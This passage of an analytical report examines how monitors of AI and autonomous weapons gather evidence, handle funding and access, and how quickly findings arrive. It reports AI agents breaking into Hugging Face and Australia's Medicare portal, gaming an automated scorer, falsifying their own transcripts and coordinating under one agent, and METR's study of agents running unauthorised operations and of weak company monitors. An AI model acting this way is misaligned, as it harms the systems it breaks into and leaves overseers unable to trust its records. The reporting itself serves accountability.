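| Reporting | Explain the method so that others can repeat it, and include gaps and facts that favour the accused |

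The protocol warns that people without phones, education or a good connection are missing from online material, so a casualty recorder who relies on Facebook will probably miss deaths in remote villages. It also tells investigators to check who funds a source and to watch for circular reporting, in which outlets repeat one another.

The protocol fits AI systems badly because it preserves what a web page displayed at one moment. That works for a video or a post, but a perfect capture of a chatbot's answer preserves only that answer. The model may respond differently to the same question a minute later, and the company may replace the model the next day. A monitor should therefore also save the exact question, the settings and the model version, and ask the question many times. Others can then test a finding such as "The model proposed the school as a target in 12 of 100 runs", at least until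 the company withdraws that version. With an open-weight model, the monitor can also keep a copy of the model and record its hash.

To verify a video, investigators can use landmarks to work out where it was filmed and shadows to work out when. But a video of a drone strike could pass both checks without showing whether a person or a program picked the target. The records that would show this, including software logs and target scores, are seldom online. The protocol allows investigators to combine open sources with confidential ones, but following it doesn't give them access to the logs.

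The 2020 version of the protocol has a deepfake satellite image on its cover, and its text warns about bias when investigators process data with algorithms. But the protocol has no specific procedure for a case like the Hugging Face inquiry, in which a model read most of the evidence. Investigators who use a model this way should at least keep the instructions they gave it and its outputs.

### Why repeated reports are not independent

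A numerical example helps explain the protocol's warning about circular reporting. Suppose there are 100 claims that software selected the target of a strike, ten of them true, and that a news report supports six of the true claims and nine of the 90 false ones. A report is then six times as likely when the claim is true (60% against 10%). Six of the 15 claims with a report are true, so one report should raise an official's belief in a claim from 10% to 40%, which is still below the civil standard of proof.

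Now suppose three articles support the same claim. If three reporters investigated separately, the combined evidence would be 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds would rise from 1:9 to 216:9, or 24:1, which is a probability of 96%. But if the second and third reporters only rewrote the first article, they would have written the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so their articles add no evidence and the probability stays at 40%.

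Many real cases fall between copied reports and independent ones. A second reporter might phone the forensic team and look at photographs of the wreckage. If that made the evidence twice as strong, belief would rise to 57%. The starting figures are also judgements. An official who thought the claim had an even chance of being true would reach 86% after one report and 99.5% after three. The error from counting copies looks smaller in this case, but it still cuts the official's remaining doubt from one in seven to about one in 200.

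A reader can check whether articles are independent by tracing each one back to its original observer. Shared mistakes suggest a common source. For example, any account that gives $7.34 million for the Pentagon's underwater drones very probably goes back to the faulty transcript. The 2021 headlines about the Kargu-2 in Libya similarly came from one passage in a UN report.

### Machine-compiled incident databases

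Databases that collect news automatically are especially prone to this error. The OECD's incident database, which also overstates what is known about Minab, uses software to summarise articles about an event and classify whether it counts as an incident. In its entry on the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, the AI-generated summary describes the strike as one of the first "confirmed" cases of lethal force by AI without real-time human oversight.

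The explanation below the summary bases this only on what "the article" explicitly states. The software treated a newspaper's account of Ukrainian officials' claims as confirmation of those claims. The summary also describes the drone striking the petrol station, while more detailed accounts describe it hitting an apartment building first. A disclaimer on the page tells readers not to report the information as the OECD's official view, but someone who sees only the summary in a search result could easily miss it.

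An earlier entry, OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine*, lists seven articles from 9 to 11 June 2025. Two are from the same outlet, and most of the seven trace back to a single disclosure by Ukraine's defence intelligence service. The software classified six as reports of an AI incident. If an official treated those six as independent evidence, each six times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, their confidence in the claim would rise from 10% to 99.98%. Counting the disclosure once, with the same weight as one report, would justify only 40%.

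But according to the software's own note, the seventh article, from the Kyiv Post, "explicitly states that current drones do not use AI for control". The entry as a whole still remained an "incident". The software also inferred harm from the drone's use in a war, without identifying anyone the drone had killed or injured.

Such databases are still a quick way to find articles, including some in languages a researcher might not have searched. But a count of their entries mostly measures press attention. The OECD could make the entries much more useful by naming the original source of each claim and showing when an article contradicts the summary.

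### Who pays, and who grants access

Monitors often call themselves independent, but an organisation can take no money from a company and still need its permission to see anything. The table compares METR, Airwars and Stop Killer Robots with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is based in Geneva and gets much of its money from states.

| Monitor | Published terms on money | Main dependence |
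|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small European AI Office contract. No money from AI companies, but free use of their models | AI companies, for unreleased models and internal records |
| Airwars | Foundations, research grants and public donations. Its board decides on each grant | Local reports, and armies for the details of strikes |
| Stop Killer Robots | A finance section in its annual report | The research team belongs to the campaign |
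| UNIDIR | Voluntary contributions, $12.9 million from 37 donors in 2023 | States, which both fund it and use its research |

METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier described such donations as acceptable within limits, for example if they did not come from senior decision-makers (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*). The new rule is clearly better. Free use of the companies' models is still a form of payment. METR could now afford to pay for some of that use, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*), but it can't buy access to models that companies haven't released.

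Airwars' *Funding* lists the group's supporters by name and states that they receive no private information from its documentation work. The list includes the Google News Initiative. That support matters more now that Airwars investigates AI in targeting, because Google was Project Maven's first contractor. The list also includes academic partnerships funded by UK Research and Innovation, a public body. In an old appeal for donations, *Tracking civilian deaths*, Airwars promised to refuse money from governments involved in the fighting in Iraq, Syria or Libya, and Britain was bombing Iraq and Syria at the time. The grants don't necessarily break that promise, because research councils choose projects at arm's length from ministers, but Airwars should explain how it reconciles the two.

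If a monitor names its funders but not the amounts they gave, readers also can't tell how much it depends on any one of them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* is better because it gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can see that Epoch AI relies heavily on one donor.

Government funding raises a similar question. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* lists donors including Australia, Canada and Chile, and a newer version of the page includes the United States, a leading opponent of a binding treaty. UNIDIR asks donors for multi-year funding that is not tied to a particular project. This helps protect its independence, because a government that pays for one study can influence which questions the institute asks, even if it doesn't influence the answers.

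Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists the safeguards: no payment that depends on the result, no other grants or investments from those companies, and no work on a company by staff with a financial interest in it. A fee is at least visible, but it still gives an evaluator a reason to keep its customers happy. METR avoids the fee but has a similar reason to keep companies happy, because it relies on them for access.

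Future employers can influence findings too. Barnes writes that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, and a researcher who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it. But staff who come from AI companies also bring expertise, and Barnes herself worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Evaluators could easily require staff to disclose job talks and withdraw from any assessment of the company involved.

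### Do campaigners select their evidence?

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the campaign's mission as a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Critics can fairly object that the campaign had reached its conclusion before much of the evidence existed. It would have little reason to publicize contrary cases, such as a weapon that hit only a radar or aborted an attack near civilians. Everything it publishes could be accurate and still mislead if it left such cases out.

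The campaign's language sometimes supports the criticism. In Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chair's message describes 166 states as "voting against the machine". The UN resolution they supported set up consultations in New York and did not prohibit anything.

Campaigners can defend their findings by pointing to their open data. The register of state positions is public, so a government can point out mistakes in its own profile. Open data helps less with omissions, because readers can't check a weapon or a strike that was never listed. Monitors can reduce this problem by publishing their rules for inclusion before they start collecting data, and later publishing a list of the cases they rejected.

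Advocacy groups can also point to separate research teams as evidence of independence. Automated Decision Research has its own name and publications, but it is still part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The separation would be more convincing if the team had a guaranteed budget and could publish findings that the campaign's leaders disliked.

A monitor can best show that it is credible through a record of findings that hurt its own case. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that some of the first 25 systems in its weapons monitor were not autonomous weapons, which gave opponents a smaller number to quote. Airwars says its goals include pressing governments to take responsibility for the harm they cause, but it keeps a grade for cases in which the dead were combatants or another force was probably to blame. An official can test any monitor by asking which case it last dropped and why. The Berkeley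 Protocol similarly suggests that investigators work out at the start of an inquiry what exonerating evidence would look like, so that they can search for it.

### Do evaluators soften findings to keep access?

METR itself has provided the best evidence for this charge. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) described the terms in unusual detail.

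The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove private facts about themselves. They could also withdraw without any announcement until they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR explained that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the terms and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

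It is good practice for researchers to leave out claims they can't defend, but the missing comparisons are a loss because a legislator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. One reader commented under the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That is probably right for now, because nothing requires the companies to take part.

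METR stands by its conclusions, which were fairly critical. It found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but could not have made these operations very hard to shut down. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. However, a company that already warns about the dangers of AI may not mind a report that AI is dangerous. Reporting that the company's managers had ignored an alarm would be a harder test of an evaluator's independence.

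METR's terms with AI companies have improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements and should not count as an audit, because METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Later agreements let METR publish certain reports, but only after the company had reviewed and approved them. The 2026 assessment did not require that approval for the report as a whole.

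Secrecy still limits what readers can check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but few people can then spot a mistake or notice that a finding became milder between drafts. An outside reviewer trusted by both sides could compare METR's private and public reports and state whether the differences changed the conclusions.

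### General Townsend's attack on Airwars

Armies often accuse monitors of bad data. In 2017, during the US-led coalition's war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Airwars published an article with Foreign Policy magazine about civilian deaths in the Syrian city of Raqqa. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had just finished a year commanding the coalition, wrote a long rebuttal. Airwars (2017) disagreed with much of it but published it in full, a good example of the right to reply.

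Townsend argued that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not investigate as thoroughly as the coalition. He wrote that the coalition had assessed 270 allegations from Airwars and found 258 "non-credible", which he divided into three groups.

| Reason for "non-credible" | Allegations | Share of the 258 |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition strike near the place | 119 | 46% |
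| Date or place too vague to assess | 60 | 23% |
| Not enough evidence, or still under assessment | 79 | 31% |

The first group is the most serious problem for Airwars. Russian, Syrian and Iraqi aircraft were bombing some of the same areas, so residents could easily have blamed the wrong force. But the coalition's conclusion depends on the accuracy of its own strike records, which outsiders could not examine. In the second group, the coalition had shown only that it could not identify the event, not that nobody died. The third group includes cases that were still open, and calling those non-credible was wrong.

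The coalition had therefore weighed and rejected the evidence of harm in at most 79 of the 270 cases. Airwars later found that the coalition often did no more than complete a checklist. Townsend's acceptance rate may also have been low because the coalition had already logged the best-documented incidents itself, so the allegations it obtained from Airwars were the weaker ones.

Townsend also wrote that 0.32% of the coalition's 51,038 "engagements", or about 163, had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. The rate is about 0.7% if the same reports are divided by the coalition's 24,160 strikes, each of which can include several engagements. The coalition itself decided which reports were credible, so neither rate is independent evidence that the bombing was precise.

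Reporters for The New York Times Magazine tested the coalition's claim of precision by visiting strike sites in northern Iraq over 18 months and comparing what they found with coalition data. Their 2017 article, *The Uncounted*, reposted by Muckraker Farm, reports that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. This supports Airwars much better than another article quoting its database would, because the reporters gathered their own evidence. It doesn't confirm Airwars' totals, because the reporters covered only part of Iraq.

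The coalition later admitted more deaths. Almukhtar (2017), in *U.S. Airstrikes on ISIS Have Killed Hundreds, Maybe Thousands of Civilians*, compared 352 officially confirmed deaths with at least 3,100 in Airwars' data. By December, according to Common Dreams (2017), the official figure was 801 and Airwars' was 5,961. Airwars' count had gone from nearly nine times the official figure to a little over seven times. Some of the new admissions concerned recent strikes, so not all of the increase in the official figure came from the coalition accepting deaths it had previously denied.

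In one particularly large reversal, the coalition admitted in June 2018 that it had killed at least 40 civilians in a March 2017 strike near Raqqa, as Airwars reported. This was very probably the school bombing that a UN commission had called one of the deadliest incidents of the war. The coalition had long stood by its own account of that bombing.

These comparisons show that the early official counts were too low, but not how accurate Airwars was. Researchers could measure its accuracy by taking all the incidents Airwars had graded by a certain date and counting how many in each grade the coalition eventually accepted, though the result would partly reflect the coalition's willingness to admit mistakes. Visiting a random sample of strike sites, including those where nobody had reported deaths, would test both Airwars' and the coalition's figures.

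## How quickly findings arrive

Even a credible finding is of little use to a delegate who has already voted. The delay between an event and a decision-maker's desk has four parts:

- discovery, until someone outside the army or company learns of the event,
- access, until a monitor can examine the evidence,
- analysis, until the monitor has a finding it is willing to defend, and
- delivery, until a person who can act on the finding reads it.

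The remedy depends on which part takes longest. More analysts would not help with an event that nobody outside has heard of.

### Five dated cases

| Case | From | To | Delay | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike in Zaporizhzhia | 6 July 2026 | 23 August 2026, The New York Times' investigation | 48 days | Access and analysis together |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 13 July 2026, when the intrusion ended | 26 August 2026, the outside researchers' report | 44 days | Access, about 30 days |
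| Break-in at Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | 10 September 2026, OpenAI's email to the government | 83 days | Discovery, all 83 days |
| Maven's role in the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | October 2019 | 2026, Katrina Manson's book | Six to seven years | Discovery |
| Maven's arrival in Somalia | December 2017 | 18 November 2026, first published casualty comparison | Almost nine years | Discovery |

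Two of these figures depend on how one counts the days. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* links to the newspaper's investigation at a web address dated 24 August, which would make the first delay 49 days. For Medicare, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June and 10 September, 84 days apart, but the first date is in American time and the second in Australian time.

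In Zaporizhzhia, discovery took almost no time, because the explosion killed people in a large city. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that air defence commanders first inferred from the Nvidia modules and missing antennas that the drones were autonomous, and that investigators later confirmed it. Meduza does not date the forensic team's conclusions or the reporters' visit, so it is unclear how much of the 48 days went to gaining access and how much to analysis. The team also had a head start. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine had found the same computer in the V2U in June 2025 and linked it to an upgraded Shahed drone weeks later.

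Most of the delay in the Hugging Face case came from waiting for access to transcripts. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, but the outside researchers did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until 15 August. They spent two days working on the transcripts at OpenAI and submitted their final draft on 19 August. OpenAI's two rounds of redactions took another week.

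The Medicare delay was different because only OpenAI could have reported the break-in, and the company did not know about it for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without that email.

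The message was then delayed because OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The 83 days measure only how long OpenAI took to tell the government, and an independent investigation would have taken longer.

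In the two Maven cases, outsiders knew about the deaths long before they knew about the software. NPR published a survivor's account of the 2019 attack within weeks, but nobody outside could ask about Maven's part in it until Manson's book came out. For Somalia, the comparison covers the two years after Maven arrived, so nobody could have finished it before December 2019. Airwars released its Somalia data in February 2020, as The Intercept reported at the time. Airwars could have published a rough version of the comparison that spring if the Pentagon had already disclosed when Maven arrived, but the lack of that date probably delayed it by more than six years.

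### Two clocks

Epoch AI found that, from 2024 to mid-2026, a model led its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. The findings on Zaporizhzhia and Hugging Face therefore took about as long as a typical model leads the index. Findings that take this long can still be useful, because the next leader may be only slightly better. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 28% in 44 days. Most of what researchers learn about one model's behaviour probably still applies to its successor, unless the company has fixed the fault.

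A nine-year delay is far more damaging. In December 2017, OpenAI had not released its first GPT model, and Maven was a set of image-recognition programs. The Somalia comparison therefore reveals little about the system that US forces used in Iran in 2026.

For weapons, a better measure of change is how fast an army deploys them. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous Molniya drones in May 2026, and a Ukrainian adviser counted dozens of attacks a day by late October. The Times' investigation appeared between those dates, early enough for other governments to prepare.

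The political calendar leaves less time. The CCW expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Review Conference opened 72 days later, on 16 November. If a monitor had begun investigating a new strike on the day the expert group finished, a delay like the one in Zaporizhzhia would have meant publishing on 23 October, leaving delegates just over three weeks to read the finding and consult their capitals. A delay like the one in the Medicare case would have meant publishing on 27 November, a week after the conference.

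Airwars published its Somalia comparison on 18 November, the third day of the conference. Most delegations would have had their instructions by then. The timing probably made little difference to the outcome, since Maven is a decision-support system and the conference was about autonomous weapons. Slower investigations now have a better chance of influencing the talks, because states agreed to continue work on a possible instrument until 2028, as LB.ua reports.

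### Speed against accuracy

OpenAI's delay over Medicare was partly deliberate. Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone affected. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

He is right about warnings. Services Australia did not need to know why an agent had broken in before taking the portal offline, and with a short notice on 12 August it could have closed the hole about a month sooner. But early warnings also take work to check. Services Australia needed five days to confirm a fairly detailed notice, and OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If many of those notices had been mistaken, dozens of security teams would have lost days of work and might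 have taken the next notice less seriously.

A public explanation of an incident needs stronger evidence than a warning does, because people repeat it and corrections seldom reach all of them. Fortune reported in late July that OpenAI's agents wanted the answers to their test. That explanation needed correcting four weeks later, when Wijk and colleagues attributed the incident mainly to the automated scorer.

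The early account had some basis but was incomplete. An AI model sorted 100 of the agents by motive and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check that sorting closely, so even the corrected account is provisional.

Their drafts improved with the extra time. They submitted the first on 1 August, 19 days after the intrusion ended, and it contained no confident conclusions. By 7 August they had a much fuller draft and a rough idea of what it lacked. They had taken 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent whose transcript they had. The sample was tiny, but it showed that the draft might be missing important events. OpenAI then traced six of the same 15 messages and ran a larger test, which confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing.

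The researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that they had misread "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, as a stage in a joint project. It was part of the name of an agent that organised much of the work. A report published in early August could have repeated that mistake and understated how far one agent was directing the others.

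### Ways to shorten the delay

Standing access lets a monitor start work without negotiating terms after each incident. In the Hugging Face case, it could have saved most of the 13 days between the public disclosure and the researchers' agreement with OpenAI. It would help much less with finding incidents. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for similar incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. METR's recent funding commitments total about $71 million, which would pay for less than five months of that search.

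Access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or a company's internal records has much more to lose, and a single theft could persuade companies to withdraw access from all evaluators.

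OpenAI's own monitoring has done the most so far to speed up discovery. The company told the Sydney hearing that it now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. This allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it still depends on the company reporting itself. Australia is considering a law that would make such reports mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

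Casualty recorders revise their files continuously, so they don't have to wait for certainty before publishing. On 15 November 2025, explosions hit the Somali town of Jamaame during a US air campaign. The Guardian (2026) published a detailed account seven months later, in June, and Airwars added the article to its archive of sources. A recorder that published only a fixed annual report would have had to wait for the next edition or issue a correction.

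However, old totals stay in circulation. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* gives an Airwars estimate of at least 216 civilians killed or injured by US strikes in Somalia. That count ends in May 2025, so it leaves out Jamaame, the article's subject. The article gives the end date, but a reader could easily miss it. Recorders could reduce this problem by making the end date part of the headline figure and keeping every earlier version online.

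Provisional grades also let Airwars publish a claim before it is settled, and let later users decide how much uncertainty to accept. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a regional network, used Airwars' records of 884 air operations in four countries. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the network left out disputed and unclassifiable incidents and took the lowest estimate for the rest. The result, at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded between 2007 and May 2025, is easy to defend but probably too low, because some of the disputed incidents will have been real. Less careful users may report figures that are too high, because they can copy a number without its grade.

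Monitors can also time a report to a meeting, as the Landmine Monitor usually does. Finished findings may then go unpublished for months, or researchers may rush unfinished ones to meet the date. A known publication date also gives the accused time to prepare. In March 2019, hours before Amnesty International released a report on US strikes in Somalia, AFRICOM added a line acknowledging reports of civilian casualties to a press release, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The line may have been an attempt to soften the criticism, but the pressure seems to have worked, since AFRICOM admitted its first two civilian deaths in Somalia less than three weeks later.

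### When late evidence still matters

Courts work on a much longer timescale than disarmament meetings. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. In a civil case, a Dutch district court ruled in November 2022 that the Netherlands had to compensate relatives of civilians killed in a 2007 attack on a compound in Chora, Afghanistan, because the state had not adequately shown why its forces considered the compound a military target. Records of how a target was chosen can therefore decide a case 15 years after an attack. This gives armies good reason to keep the output of their targeting software, and monitors good reason to ask for it even when the software is obsolete.

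Late evidence can also reopen an official assessment. AFRICOM confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but concluded that the evidence did not meet its standard, which requires a link to civilian deaths to be more likely than not. AFRICOM says it could resume the assessment if new information emerges. A monitoring network led by the UN's refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area from 16 to 18 November, but its data also cover ground fighting, so they cannot show who was responsible for each death. Witness interviews or fragments from the damaged homes could still change AFRICOM's conclusion.

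Some official claims are discredited only when internal documents become public. In December 2009, a US attack in al-Ma'jalah, Yemen, killed 41 civilians, according to a Yemeni parliamentary committee. Yemen's government claimed the attack as its own, but a leaked American diplomatic cable later revealed that this was an agreed cover story. In Somalia, internal AFRICOM documents obtained by The Intercept listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The documents show that the command knew of the allegations, but do not prove them. When The Intercept reported this in February 2020, AFRICOM still acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for 2019. It first admitted some in April 2020, when it said in its first quarterly report on civilian casualties that a strike in February 2019 had killed two civilians and injured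 three.

The Maven revelations could be useful in the same way. Shabibi names the farm worker who survived the 2019 attack in Barisha as Barakat. He or a lawyer acting for him can now ask whether the officials who rejected his claim, or those who later reviewed it, knew that software had picked out his vehicle, and what they did to check it.
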